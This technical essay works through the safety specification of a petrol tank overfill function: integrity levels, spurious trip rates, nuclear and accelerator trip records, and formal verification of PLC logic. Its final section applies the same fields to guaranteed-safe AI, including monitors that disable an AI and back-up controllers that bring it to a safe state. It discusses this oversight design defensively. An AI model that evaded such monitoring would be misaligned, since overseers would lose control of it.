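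A higher safe failure fraction can qualify a device for a higher SIL even when the device is no more likely to work on demand. Suppose a simple valve has one safe failure for each dangerous undetected one, so its fraction is 50%. Used alone, it qualifies only for SIL 1. If a design change doubles the rate of false closures and leaves the dangerous failure rate unchanged, the fraction rises to 67% and the valve qualifies for SIL 2. The standard excludes failures that have no effect, so manufacturers cannot inflate the fraction with irrelevant faults, but false closures still count.

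A device's systematic capability is the highest SIL for which its development methods are good enough. Lundteigen reproduces part of IEC 61508's list of methods for hardware. Project management and documentation are mandatory at every SIL, but need to be only minimally thorough at SIL 1 and SIL 2, more thorough at SIL 3 and highly thorough at SIL 4. Developers must also choose at least one method from a group that includes simulation, inspection and formal methods. If one logic solver serves both the SIL 2 tank and a SIL 3 reactor, IEC requires it to meet SIL 3 unless the tank's function cannot interfere with the reactor's.

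Competence requirements apply at every integrity level. The site has to train the people who operate, test and modify the system. An independent team has to assess the work before start-up and again at intervals, for example every five years. According to Lundteigen, one or two assessors typically need a few days to prepare and one or two days on site. They check only some of the documents, so they can miss a fault in a test procedure they did not sample.

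The integrity rows of the tank's sheet can now be filled in as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mode of operation | Low-demand, with an estimated 0.05 demands a year |
| Target PFDavg and SIL | PFDavg of at most 0.002; SIL 2, including its requirements for redundancy, development methods and competence |
| Proof test interval | At most one year for the sensor, logic solver and both valves, including a leakage test of each valve |

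### Criticisms and replies

One objection to these calculations is that they are falsely precise. The PFDavg of 0.0014 is an estimate based on failure rates that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The target of 0.002 is no more certain, since it depends on a rough estimate of human error and a policy choice about what risk of death is tolerable.

IEC defines the levels numerically to give engineers an objective target for comparing designs, and the calculation is most useful for such comparisons. If all the assumed rates for the sensor and valves double, the PFDavg is 0.0106 with one valve and 0.0028 with two, so the second valve still reduces it by a factor of nearly four. The predicted frequency of deaths is much less reliable. An engineer can allow for some of the uncertainty by using a failure rate from the cautious end of its range, as the second route in IEC 61508 requires.

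The more serious criticism is that PFDavg leaves out most systematic failures. Lundteigen replies that a SIL also prescribes working methods, but this does not settle the matter because nobody can say how many errors those methods prevent.

Field data cover part of the gap, because if technicians record every valve that fails to close, the failure rate includes some installation and maintenance errors as well as wear. Norwegian companies and researchers also developed their own calculation method, PDS, partly to overcome weaknesses in how IEC 61508 treats common causes and classifies failures, as Lundteigen (2007) explains in *PDS method*. Neither field data nor PDS helps much with an error specific to one site.

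Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has left the tank's function disabled, as happened with the padlock at Buncefield. Adding this to the calculated PFDavg gives about 0.015 with one valve and 0.011 with two. Both totals are several times the target and outside the SIL 2 band. Checking after every test that the function is back in service might reduce the 1% to 0.1%. With one valve, the total would then be 0.0064, so the check would reduce the total more than adding a second valve would. With both the check and the second valve, the total would be about 0.0024, still slightly above the target.

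## Limiting spurious trips

A function can meet its target PFDavg and still stop deliveries unnecessarily. If the solenoid valve's coil burns out while petrol is flowing, the example tank's filling valve closes even though the level is well below 19.84 m. The tank is then in its safe state, but IEC still requires the specification to state a maximum allowable spurious trip rate.

### Why a safe failure still matters

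Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, slides for a textbook chapter, list the reasons for limiting false trips. A false trip loses production, stopping and restarting stresses equipment, and the restart can lead to an accident. The Texas City explosion, for example, happened during a start-up, although that start-up followed planned maintenance. Occasionally the false action is itself dangerous, as when an airbag inflates in a moving car.

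Staff who see repeated false alarms also lose confidence in the system. If the operators of the example tank distrusted the function enough to bypass it during one delivery in 100, or about once every two years, this would do as much harm as the 1% chance of a disabled function considered earlier.

The standards give little guidance on setting a limit. IEC 61511 calls for designers to estimate and consider the spurious trip rate, but Lundteigen and Rausand point out that it does not specify how. The OREDA database classifies spurious trips as critical failures because they stop production.

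### Where false trips come from

*Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) distinguishes three events that engineers often confuse. A spurious operation is one device acting without a demand, a spurious trip is the whole function acting without a demand, and a spurious shutdown is the process stopping without a demand. If two of three sensors must agree before the function trips, one sensor's false signal is a spurious operation but causes no trip. A process can also shut down without a spurious trip, for example because a pump fails.

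Three kinds of event contribute to a function's spurious trip rate. The first is a component failure that triggers the action, such as the burnt-out coil. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) describes these trips as a side effect of fail-safe designs such as the tank's de-energise-to-trip valve.

The second is a false demand. The system may respond to something harmless that resembles the hazard, as when a flame detector responds to reflected sunlight. It may also correctly detect something that nobody intended as a demand, such as a welder's flame. Human error often causes this second kind, as when a technician raises the level sensor's float on the wrong tank, which produces a genuine high reading and stops a delivery. Ten more seconds of filtering would prevent some false demands on the example tank but would use about 7 mm of height.

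The third is a dangerous fault that the system detects in itself, if the specified response is to go to the safe state. The tank's sheet specifies this response for the sensor and logic solver. At an assumed rate of 0.000001 detected dangerous failures an hour, the sensor adds about 0.009 trips a year. These trips stop the delivery, though they are arguably not false, since the protection had been lost.

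### Voting arrangements

"1oo2" (one out of two) means that either of two devices can trip the function, and "2oo3" means that any two of three devices must act to trip it. In the table, λ is the rate at which one device acts falsely, β is the share of these failures with a common cause, and R is the average repair time. The figures are for the tank's level sensor, with an assumed λ of 0.000001 an hour, a β of 10% and repairs within 72 hours. The PFDavg figures use the dangerous failure rate given earlier, 0.0000002 an hour, with yearly tests and the same β.

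| Arrangement | Approximate spurious trip rate | False trips a year | PFDavg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λ | 0.0088 | 0.00088 |
| 1oo2 | 2λ | 0.018 | 0.00009 |
| 2oo2 | βλ + 2λ²R | 0.0009 | 0.0018 |
| 2oo3 | βλ + 6λ²R | 0.0009 | 0.00009 |

A second sensor in a 1oo2 arrangement makes a failure to act about ten times less likely but doubles the false trips, because either sensor can cause one. A 2oo2 arrangement has the opposite effect. A 2oo3 arrangement reduces both failures to act and false trips to about a tenth of those for a single sensor, because one faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one.

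In a 2oo3 arrangement, the three sensors together give false signals at a rate of 3λ. A false signal causes a trip if either of the other two sensors also gives one before the first is repaired, which has a probability of about 2λR. The spurious trip rate is therefore about 6λ²R, plus βλ from common causes. In general, an arrangement that needs k of n devices to trip can tolerate n − k failures to act and k − 1 false signals.

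The 1oo2 formula slightly overstates the spurious trip rate, because one cause that activates both devices produces one trip instead of two. The exact rate is (2 − β)λ. Lundteigen and Rausand call the corresponding result for three devices "slightly odd" because it makes common causes look beneficial, but the counting is correct.

Common causes account for nearly all the false trips of the 2oo3 arrangement, so the accuracy of its calculated rate depends mainly on the estimate of β. The usual IEC checklist for β may not suit false trips. As Lundteigen and Rausand explain, a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early. Loss of air supply closes every valve that depends on it. The Norwegian PDS method doubles the common cause term for 2oo3, which would give 0.0018 false trips a year, still only a fifth of the rate for one sensor.

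Slow repairs also raise the spurious trip rate. A 2oo3 group with one sensor stuck on "high" behaves like a 1oo2 pair until someone repairs the sensor. If repairs took a year instead of 72 hours, the spurious trip rate would rise by roughly 40%.

Voting is easy for sensors because the logic solver can compare their signals, but for valves it depends on the pipework. Two shut-off valves in series form a 1oo2 arrangement, since closing either stops the flow, while two in parallel branches form a 2oo2 arrangement, since both must close. A 2oo3 valve arrangement needs more valves and pipes. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a pipeline protected against high pressure by four sensors, two of which must detect it to trigger a trip, and two valves in series, either of which can stop the flow.

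### False trips on the example tank

Assume that the tank's logic solver trips falsely at a rate of 0.0000001 an hour and each valve at 0.000002, with the sensor at 0.000001 as before. With one valve, the spurious trip rate is

(0.000001 + 0.0000001 + 0.000002) × 8,760 ≈ 0.027 a year,

or one false trip in 37 years. The second valve, which the tank needs to meet its PFDavg target, raises the rate to 0.045 a year, or one in 22 years. Real demands come about 0.05 times a year, so nearly half of all trips would be false.

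However, most of those false trips would not interrupt a delivery. The tank fills for about 300 hours a year, so if the equipment is equally likely to fail at any hour, only 0.0015 false trips a year would happen during a delivery. Equipment failures would cause about 3% of the trips during deliveries. An operator who sees the valve close while petrol is flowing should therefore assume that the tank is too full, unless the site has a history of false demands. The same rates would not justify that assumption on a unit that runs all year, such as most of a refinery.

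The valves cause almost four-fifths of the false trips, so improving the sensors would reduce them only slightly. Replacing the single sensor with a 2oo3 group would reduce false trips from 0.045 to 0.037 a year and PFDavg from 0.0014 to about 0.0006. A 1oo2 pair would achieve the same PFDavg with one fewer sensor, but false trips would rise to about 0.053 a year.

### Choosing the limit

The simplest way to set a limit is by the cost of a false trip. Suppose each one costs the depot £20,000 in delays and call-outs. The 2oo3 sensors would avoid 0.008 trips a year, saving about £160 a year, which would not cover the cost of two more sensors. On a refinery unit where a trip costs £2 million, the same change would save £16,000 a year and could easily be worthwhile.

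The other basis is the added risk of each stop and restart. The tank's second valve reduces the estimated frequency of fatal overfills from 0.000027 to 0.000007 a year and adds 0.0175 false trips a year. To cancel the benefit, each false trip would need a probability of killing someone of

0.00002 / 0.0175 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 900. That is implausibly high for a filling valve that closes in 30 to 45 seconds, so the second valve is worth having on safety grounds. The answer could be different for a furnace or a reactor with a hazardous start-up.

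The same reasoning can set a limit on false trips. Fatal overfills account for 0.000007 of the tolerable 0.00001 deaths a year, which leaves 0.000003 for deaths caused by false trips. If one false trip in 100,000 led to a death, the site could accept 0.3 false trips a year. If one in 10,000 did, the limit would be 0.03, and the two-valve design would exceed it. This is stricter than the Health and Safety Executive's guidance requires, because the tolerable frequency applies to a single accident scenario and deaths from restarts belong to a different one. But it prevents a team from reducing one risk by creating a larger one elsewhere.

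For the tank, a limit well below 0.3 is easy to achieve. The entry could read:

> The function trips without a demand at most once in ten years on average, from all causes combined. The site records and investigates every spurious trip, including those between deliveries.

Equipment failures and detected sensor faults account for a little over half of this allowance, and the rest is for false demands and human error. If false trips occur at the maximum allowed rate, the probability of two or more in one year is about 0.5%, so a second one within a year would be a good reason to look for a systematic cause.

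Some engineers have proposed spurious trip levels as a counterpart to safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers a probability of 0.01 to 0.1 that the function causes a false trip, level 2 covers 0.001 to 0.01, and there is no highest level. Each company chooses the level a function needs based on how much a false trip would cost. In one example, a function needs level 1 if a trip would cost €100,000 to €500,000 and level 6 if it would cost €20 million to €50 million.

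The standards do not include these levels because they mainly express economic loss, and how much a company can afford to lose depends on its finances and insurance. Supporters argue that false trips also affect safety, because shutdowns and start-ups are dangerous. That is a good reason to limit false trips, but a weaker reason to express the limit as a level. If the probability refers to one year, both of the tank's designs are in level 1, although one trips about 65% more often than the other. A limit in trips per year is more precise, and a site can compare it directly with its records.

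### Unplanned shutdowns of nuclear reactors

The American nuclear industry has a long public record of trips. A reactor trip, or scram, is a sudden shutdown, usually by inserting the control rods. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) defines an indicator that counts every unplanned scram while the reactor is running, whether automatic or manual:

indicator = scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 / hours of operation in those quarters.

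The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80% of capacity. The indicator includes justified shutdowns as well as false ones, so it is an upper limit on the spurious trip rate.

The NRC pays closer attention to a plant with a value above 3, and has further thresholds at 6 and 25. It set the first so that about 95% of plants would normally stay below it. The other two come from risk models and correspond to increases in core damage frequency of 0.00001 and 0.0001 a year. Dividing 0.0001 by 25 gives a very rough core damage risk of four in a million for each scram, though this varies considerably between plants.

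The formula can penalise a plant that runs for only part of the year. For example, three scrams in 6,000 hours give a value of 3.5. GlobalSpec reports that the Callaway plant in Missouri moved into a closer oversight category after three scrams in 2020 because it had also run for fewer hours than normal.

Scrams have become much less common. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) gives an industry figure of almost 90% fewer unplanned automatic shutdowns since 1980. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, which compiles the regulator's reports, shows a later peak of 69 scrams in 2013. The average over the last five full years was 41 a year, or about 0.44 per reactor with about 93 reactors. There were 19 scrams in 2026 up to 10 November.

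Reactors took an average of 11 days to return to 95% power after a scram. A 1,000 MW reactor that produced nothing in that time would lose 264,000 MWh, worth about $10 million at an assumed $40 per MWh. Some of that time may go to repairs the plant needed anyway, so this figure may overstate the cost of a spurious trip.

Counting trips can also discourage operators from shutting down when they should. Some industry representatives worried that NRC's scram indicator would have this effect because it includes manual scrams, which made up 315 of the 779 scrams since 2011. NRC tested a replacement for six months but kept the existing indicator because the new one would probably have missed some scrams. The same problem could arise on the tank if the site judged its operators by the number of interrupted deliveries, so the limit should apply to the equipment and its maintenance, and never discourage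 a manual stop.

A second indicator counts scrams with complications, such as a loss of the main water supply to the reactor's cooling system. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) proposes on behalf of the industry to abolish it, because the main indicator already counts these events and inspectors follow them up. The two indicators do overlap, but the main indicator's total doesn't show how many shutdowns were difficult to manage, which matters for estimating the risk of a false trip.

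### Protection and availability at particle accelerators

At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, the protective action is a beam dump, which steers the beam into an absorber block. *Introduction to Machine Protection* (2016) defines a false beam dump as one that stops operation although there is no risk, for example because a temperature sensor gives a wrong reading.

*Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016) reports that in 2012 the protection system ended two-thirds of the runs, and that about 14% of beam dumps were false. Collisions lasted six hours on average, although 8 to 12 hours would have been best for the experiments. No beam loss damaged any component that year.

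High integrity did not prevent false trips. An analysis from 2003 to 2006, summarised in CERN (2013), rated the beam dumping system at SIL 4 and predicted about eight false dumps in a year of 400 runs. That prediction covered only one subsystem. In 2012, 65% of false dumps came from a different subsystem, the electronics that detect when a magnet stops being superconducting. The main cause of these dumps was radiation, which the original predictions had left out.

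By 2024, engineers had largely solved the radiation problem and premature dumps were few (CERN, 2024). The LHC spent 53.6% of that year's proton run in collisions (Steerenberg, *Accelerator Report*, 2024), compared with 30–35% in the earlier period. Other improvements contributed, but the change shows that a facility can reduce false trips by removing their causes, without weakening its protection.

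Accelerator engineers also accept that they must sometimes disable protection, particularly during commissioning. At the LHC, they can disable some inputs only while the beam has too little energy to do damage, according to *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016). The tank could similarly have a bypass switch that works only while the hand valve on the filling line is closed.

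Spurious trips are harder to limit on larger machines. *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) estimates that a proposed successor to the LHC would need about 12,000 beam loss monitors. If any one of them could dump the beam and each gave a false signal once in 100 years, there would be 120 false dumps a year. To keep the total to ten a year, each monitor could give a false signal only once in 1,200 years.

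## Writing the specification in formal logic and checking it

Engineers can now complete the example tank's sheet. The output action follows from the choice of two valves, and the bypass entry follows from the Health and Safety Executive's advice against overrides during filling.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The level passes 20.00 m during a transfer, and petrol escapes and forms a vapour cloud that can explode and kill people |
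| Demand | Wrong tank selected, transfer not stopped or gauge stuck, and the alarm response fails; about 0.05 a year |
| Safe state | No inflow by any route, apart from leakage of at most 0.4 m³ an hour; level below 20.00 m for at least 24 hours |
| Output action | Two valves in series close on loss of power, each in 30 to 45 s; either is enough |
| Response time | 60 s from trip point to safe state; the trip point leaves another 60 s for an operator to stop the flow some other way |
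| Trip point | 19.84 m, with a sensor error of at most 20 mm; valid up to 1,200 m³ an hour |
| Mode of operation | Low-demand |
| Target PFDavg and SIL | At most 0.002; SIL 2 |
| Proof test interval | At most one year, including a leakage test of each valve |
| Spurious trip rate | At most one in ten years |
| Detected faults | A sensor or logic solver fault closes the valves; a valve fault raises an alarm, and the operator has the supplier stop pumping and closes the hand valve; no delivery until the repaired function passes a test |
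| Bypass | Possible only while the hand valve on the filling line is closed; needs an authorised signature and a time limit |
| Reset and manual shutdown | Reset from the control room once the operator has found the cause and the level is below 19.44 m; a manual switch cuts power to the valves without the logic solver |

The entries are in English, which can be misread. A programmer who reads that a fault "closes the valves" cannot tell whether they should reopen when the fault clears. Writing the specification in formal logic forces the writer to settle such points. It also lets a computer check whether the program in the programmable logic controller (PLC), the usual kind of logic solver, satisfies the specification. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) notes that IEC 61511 recommends formal methods for specifying requirements.

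### Three properties of the tank

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time, and the tank's specification needs three of them. "Always P" means P is true at every moment. "Within T seconds P" means P becomes true no more than T seconds from now. "P until Q" means P stays true up to the moment Q happens, or forever if Q never happens.

Let h be the actual level, m the measured level and q the flow into the tank.

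| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Hazard | always (h < 20.00 m) |
| Function | always (if m ≥ 19.84 m, then within 120 s (q = 0 until reset)) |
| No false trip | always (if a valve closes, then m ≥ 19.84 m or there is a detected fault or a manual command) |

The function property uses 120 s because it includes the operator's extra minute. The automatic equipment has to satisfy the same formula with 60 s.

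The specification says "m ≥ 19.84 m" instead of "m rises past 19.84 m" because the controller could restart after maintenance with the level already at 19.90 m. The reading would then never rise past the trip point, so a program that waits for the crossing would never trip.

### From the function to the hazard

The function property concerns a reading and a flow, so it does not by itself prove that the petrol stays in the tank. Proving that also requires three facts: the flow raises the level by at most 40 mm a minute, the sensor reads at most 20 mm low, and surge and thermal expansion add at most 50 mm. These facts are a very small world model, and a world model for an AI system is much harder to write.

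Before the reading reaches 19.84 m, the level is below 19.86 m. Once the reading reaches 19.84 m, petrol flows for at most another two minutes. The highest possible level is therefore

19.84 + 0.02 + (0.04 × 2) + 0.05 = 19.99 m,

which is below 20.00 m.

The proof also has to cover what happens after the trip. The function property is too weak for this because it allows a reset at any level. If an operator resets the function at 19.94 m, it trips again at once but has another 120 s to stop the flow, and the level can reach 20.02 m even without surge or expansion. The sheet's rule that the level must fall below 19.44 m before a reset solves this, because the same argument then applies to the next delivery.

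The formula requires zero flow, but the safe state permits a leak of 0.4 m³ an hour, which raises the level by 0.8 mm an hour. If the level is 19.94 m when the flow stops and expansion adds 20 mm, the leak fills the remaining 40 mm to 20 m in 50 hours. The formula's "always" therefore holds only if someone closes the hand valve or lowers the level before then. The sheet's 24 hours has to become a deadline for the operators to do one of these.

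If the filling rate doubles to 80 mm a minute, the proof fails:

19.84 + 0.02 + (0.08 × 2) + 0.05 = 20.07 m.

A failed proof does not mean that every delivery would overflow the tank. If the automatic valves work, the flow stops within one minute and the level stays at or below 19.99 m. The tank can overflow only if the valves fail and petrol keeps flowing for more than about 67 s after the reading reaches the trip point.

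### Assumptions, guarantees and probabilities

The proof divides the contents of the sheet into four groups.

| Role | Contents |
|---|---|
| Goal | Hazard |
| Guarantees by the function | Safe state, output action, response time, trip point, reaction to detected faults, manual shutdown |
| Assumptions about the tank and its operators | Greatest filling rate, surge and expansion, use of reset and bypass, action within 24 hours |
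| Statements about probability | Frequency of demands, PFDavg, proof test interval, spurious trip rate |

An entry can be an assumption or a guarantee, depending on whose work an engineer is checking. The sensor's supplier guarantees the 20 mm limit on sensor error, and the programmer of the logic solver assumes it. If the reset logic enforces the 19.44 m limit, that limit becomes a guarantee instead of an assumption, which is safer than relying on an operator to remember it.

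Unstated assumptions can cause a check to fail. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe program modules that failed only for input values that the preceding module could never produce. The engineers knew these values were impossible but had not written that down. The remedy is to state the assumption and check that the preceding module satisfies it.

PFDavg needs a different kind of statement because no real valve closes every time. A suitable version is:

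> On a demand, the function stops the flow within 60 s with a probability of at least 0.998, averaged over the time between proof tests.

A logical proof cannot establish this figure, which depends on failure rates and tests. But the proof does show how to use it:

P(overfill on a demand) ≤ P(the function fails) + P(an assumption is false).

If there is a 1% chance that the sensor reads more than 20 mm low, the limit on the right rises from 0.002 to 0.012. The logic does not cover the SIL 2 requirements for working methods and competence, since they concern how people work.

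The no-false-trip property also can hold only while the hardware works, because a burnt-out coil closes a valve with no high level, detected fault or manual command. The limit of one spurious trip in ten years covers false trips caused by hardware failures.

### Darlington's shutdown systems

The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario has two independent shutdown systems, the first in Canada to rely on software. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum explain in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (2011) that the regulator had no experience with such systems and had to judge the software after the developers had written and tested it. On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, one group wrote the required behaviour as mathematical tables and another derived tables from the code. A third group then compared the two sets.

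Kelly, who took part, puts the cost of the exercise at about $18 million in the slides *Parnas Tables*. Interest on the station's construction cost came to about $1.8 million a day, so the exercise cost about as much as ten days of delay. The teams worked almost entirely by hand, and many of their members worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. A sample with 34 executable lines of code needed about 21 pages of tables.

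The regulator licensed the station in 1990 but allowed no changes to the software, because any change might have meant repeating the verification. The regulator also required a redesign that would be easier to maintain. Kelly concludes that the company spent over $30 million "with no increase in safety", and that the method did not cover the compiler or timing. This is one participant's opinion, and the exercise did give the regulator evidence it had lacked. But the criticism about timing is serious, because a correct trip signal that arrives too late doesn't protect the reactor.

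For the redesign in the 1990s, engineers wrote the tables before the code. A table for the tank's valves could look like this:

| Condition | Command to the valves |
|---|---|
| m ≥ 19.84 m, or a detected fault, or a manual command | Close |
| None of these, m < 19.44 m, and an operator resets | Open |
| None of these, and either m ≥ 19.44 m or no reset | No change |

A computer can check that exactly one row applies in every situation. Without the last row, the table would give no command at 19.60 m. If the second row omitted "none of these", a reset during a sensor fault would command the valves to open and close at the same time.

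*Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012) reports that engineers used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify about 70% of the more than 200 blocks in the design. They could rerun all these proofs overnight after a change. They also repeated the work by hand, because an error in the tool could otherwise have hidden an error in the design. Timing and tolerances were too difficult for the tools of the time, so people checked them manually.

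Much of the effort in checking code against the design was clerical. Wassyng and Lawford (2005) report in *Software tools for safety-critical software development* that collecting information about the variables took 10 to 15 times as long as analysing what the code did. They built a tool to collect it.

### Tolerances on time

Darlington's requirements describe an ideal system that responds instantly, and then specify how far a real one may differ. Wassyng, Lawford and Hu, in *Timing Tolerances in Safety-Critical Software*, show why these tolerances must be specified carefully. For example, a signal might have to stay above its limit for 300 ms before it causes a trip, so that electrical noise does not cause one. No real controller can time exactly 300 ms, so the requirement becomes 300 ± 50 ms. A signal that stays above the limit for less than 250 ms must not cause a trip, and one that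 stays above it for 350 ms must. Between those times, either result is acceptable, but the controller must not switch back and forth during a single event.

The specification also includes a response allowance, which is the maximum time from the physical event to the controller's output. The time between samples plus the processing time must fit within it, because an event can happen just after a sample. In the tank example, 11 s is available for detection and logic. If processing takes 1 s, the controller has to sample at least every 10 s, or more often if filtering also takes time.

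Engineers have since used software for some of these timing checks. *Formal Verification of Real-Time Function Blocks Using PVS* (2015) describes proofs for two nuclear subsystems whose timers have tolerances. The work revealed a failure at start-up and a missing assumption. *Safety Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (2025) checks that a motor turns off within 28 ms after the system detects a fault. This limit excludes the time needed to detect the fault, which the tank's response time includes.

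### Model checking at CERN, GSI and ITER

A model checker is a program that explores every combination of inputs and states in a model of the controller. If a property fails, the checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the failure. CERN's tool PLCverif creates the model from the controller's code and passes it to one of several checkers.

Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, used model checking on the system that keeps people away from the beam of CERN's SPS accelerator. One function monitors the doors and emergency handles and has about 10⁵⁵⁵ possible combinations of inputs and settings. The model checker verified the function's 16 properties in 41 seconds by treating many combinations together instead of trying them one at a time.

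A second function controls the change between beam and access modes. A 93-second check found a variable missing from the written specification, and a 147-second check found a bug in the conditions for releasing an access key. The engineers corrected the program before commissioning. Some other functions had too many combinations for the tool to check.

CERN later verified the personnel access system at GSI, a German accelerator laboratory, as an outside service. Separate teams wrote the requirements, the program and the formal checks. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that incomplete requirements were the most common discrepancy across CERN's projects. In these cases, the program did what the engineers wanted, but the formal requirement did not describe that behaviour correctly. For example, one rule may set an output and another reset it, with no priority defined for when both apply. Early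 specifications sometimes also left out what should happen after a hardware failure.

The GSI program used functions whose code the manufacturer does not publish. The team wrote its own version of one of these functions in about 100 lines and compared it with simulations of the original. The proof therefore assumes that the copy behaves like the original in situations nobody simulated.

*Applying Model Checking to Critical PLC Applications*, by Fernández, Darvas and colleagues, describes a check of the commands that let an operator override a protective signal at ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. These commands are similar to the tank's bypass. The code, about 1,500 lines long, is meant to accept an override only after three messages in the correct order. After some manual simplification, the first check took 29 seconds and found that the property failed. The people who wrote the property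 had forgotten that a controller ignores messages meant for another controller. They corrected the requirement, but a violation remained. Other counterexamples showed overrides succeeding with some messages out of order, or after an operator had asked to abort. When the paper was published in 2017, ITER's experts had not yet decided which of these were real faults.

The computing time is short, but people need much longer to write the properties and interpret the results. In slides on another system with around 30 safety functions, CERN gives an average of one to two minutes per check but still describes the overall effort as "big". Writing the properties can reveal mistakes before any check runs. While specifying a requirement for the tool, engineers at a magnet test plant noticed that they had misunderstood it.

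*ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which proposes a successor to PLCverif, distinguishes bounded checks, which cover a limited number of program cycles, from unbounded proofs, which cover any number. If the tank's controller runs its program every 100 ms, the 120 s deadline is 1,200 cycles. A bounded check of 1,000 cycles would end before the deadline, so it could not detect a late response.

### Errors that checking reveals

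VTT, a Finnish research institute, has used model checking in the nuclear industry since 2008. *Model-Checking I&C Logics* (2021) counts 66 confirmed design issues, some of which led to redesigns. *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation* (Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman, 2021) analyses 57 issues and finds that 37% could have caused a function to act when it wasn't needed. A team that checked only whether a function acts on demand could miss these, so the tank's no-false-trip property is worth the extra work.

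Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* describes 22 simplified cases from real projects. Several involve contradictory commands. In one, two sensors read low while two others read high, and the logic sends "start" and "stop" together. In another, the logic was supposed to let an operator disable only one of three redundant subsystems at a time, but the operator can disable all three by repeatedly turning one switch on at the exact moment another goes off.

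Other designs contain a condition that can never occur. In one, a signal takes effect only if it lasts more than five seconds, but the component before it produces pulses of exactly five seconds. Some designs fail to reset, including one whose output stays on when two contradictory inputs switch off in the same cycle. A case added in 2026 gets permanently stuck after an operator gives several opposing commands in quick succession.

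Some counterexamples involve behavior that the real process would hardly ever show, such as a measurement falling from above 10 to below 8 within a single cycle. An engineer still has to decide whether a failing sensor could produce the same readings.

A condition that never occurs can also make a property true for the wrong reason. If the tank's sensor cannot read above 19.80 m, the measured level never reaches 19.84 m, and the function property holds even while the tank overflows. One remedy is to make a claim that should be false and have the checker look for a counterexample, as the ITER team did when they claimed that an override was impossible. For the tank, an engineer would claim that the function never trips, and if the checker found no counterexample, something would be wrong.

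The same test helps with formulas that a person did not write directly. An extension to PLCverif translates requirements in structured English into temporal logic, and language models can draft formulas from ordinary English. A draft can look right but mean the wrong thing. For example, many versions of temporal logic define "until" so that the second event must eventually happen. Then a tank that stays safely shut because nobody resets it would violate the function property. A few example runs, some that should pass and some that should fail, would expose the mistake.

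### Errors that checking cannot reveal

Checking the hazard property can catch some wrong numbers. For instance, with a trip point of 19.95 m and a three-minute response, the level could reach 20.14 m, so the proof fails. Both figures would pass a check of the function property alone.

But a checker cannot verify that 20.00 m is the right limit. If the tank had an internal floating roof that struck a spar at 19.50 m, the proof would still succeed, with a highest level of 19.99 m. Only someone who knows how the tank is built could find the error.

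The checker also cannot detect a forgotten hazard. Suppose a supplier fits valves that close in five seconds. All three properties can still hold, and the tank is even less likely to overflow, but the pressure surge from the sudden closure could burst the filling line. The sheet gives a minimum closing time of 30 s, which an engineer can add as a fourth property. If nobody had thought of the surge, both the sheet and the logic would lack that minimum, and the checker would report no error.

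## Filling in the functional fields for an AI system

The tank proof combined a goal, a few facts about the tank and an argument connecting them. Guaranteed-safe AI is a proposal to justify the safety of AI systems in the same way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing cannot give enough confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss serious failures and the system may meet situations the tests did not include.

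### The definition and the tank's fields

The approach adds three components alongside the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

In the formal definition, a policy π gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions for what happens next. It returns a set because the people who write the model may not know the right probabilities. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, and the verifier V calculates or estimates that number. The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in a permissible set. For example, ψ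 could be the probability that the AI destroys a company's data within a year, and the permissible set could run from 0 to 0.001.

These components supply only some of the fields on the tank's sheet.

| Field | Counterpart in the definition | What a monitor or back-up controller adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Safety specification | |
| Demand | World model and policy, which determine how often danger arises | |
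| Target failure probability | Permissible set | |
| Safe state | None | The state to which the back-up controller brings the system |
| Trip point | None | The evidence on which the monitor acts |
| Response time | None | The time from that evidence to the safe state |
| Spurious trip rate | None | How often the monitor may act without need |
| Reset | None | The conditions for putting the AI back in charge |

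Dalrymple and colleagues discuss monitoring separately, as part of deployment. They suggest watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disabling the AI if any appear. Since disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, they also ask for a trustworthy back-up system that can reach a safe state. In their self-driving example, the back-up has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. They do not specify how quickly it must act or how many false alarms are acceptable.

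In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) find a similar idea in ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. Designers define the conditions in which the system may operate, and leaving those conditions triggers a safe fallback.

### Forbidding harm and intervening before it

The tank's hazard property, always (h < 20.00 m), contains no trip point. The specification needs one only because petrol keeps flowing in and a valve has to stop it before the level reaches 20.00 m. If each delivery came from a vessel that held less than the tank's free space, the property would be true without any intervention.

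An AI system can also meet a safety property in either way. If a verifier proves that none of the AI's possible actions leads to harm, the specification needs no trip point, response time or false-trip limit. If safety relies on intervention, the proof needs the value at which intervention starts, the longest delay before it takes effect and the greatest speed at which harm can develop. That speed is easy to forget because it depends on the AI system and its surroundings, not on the monitor.

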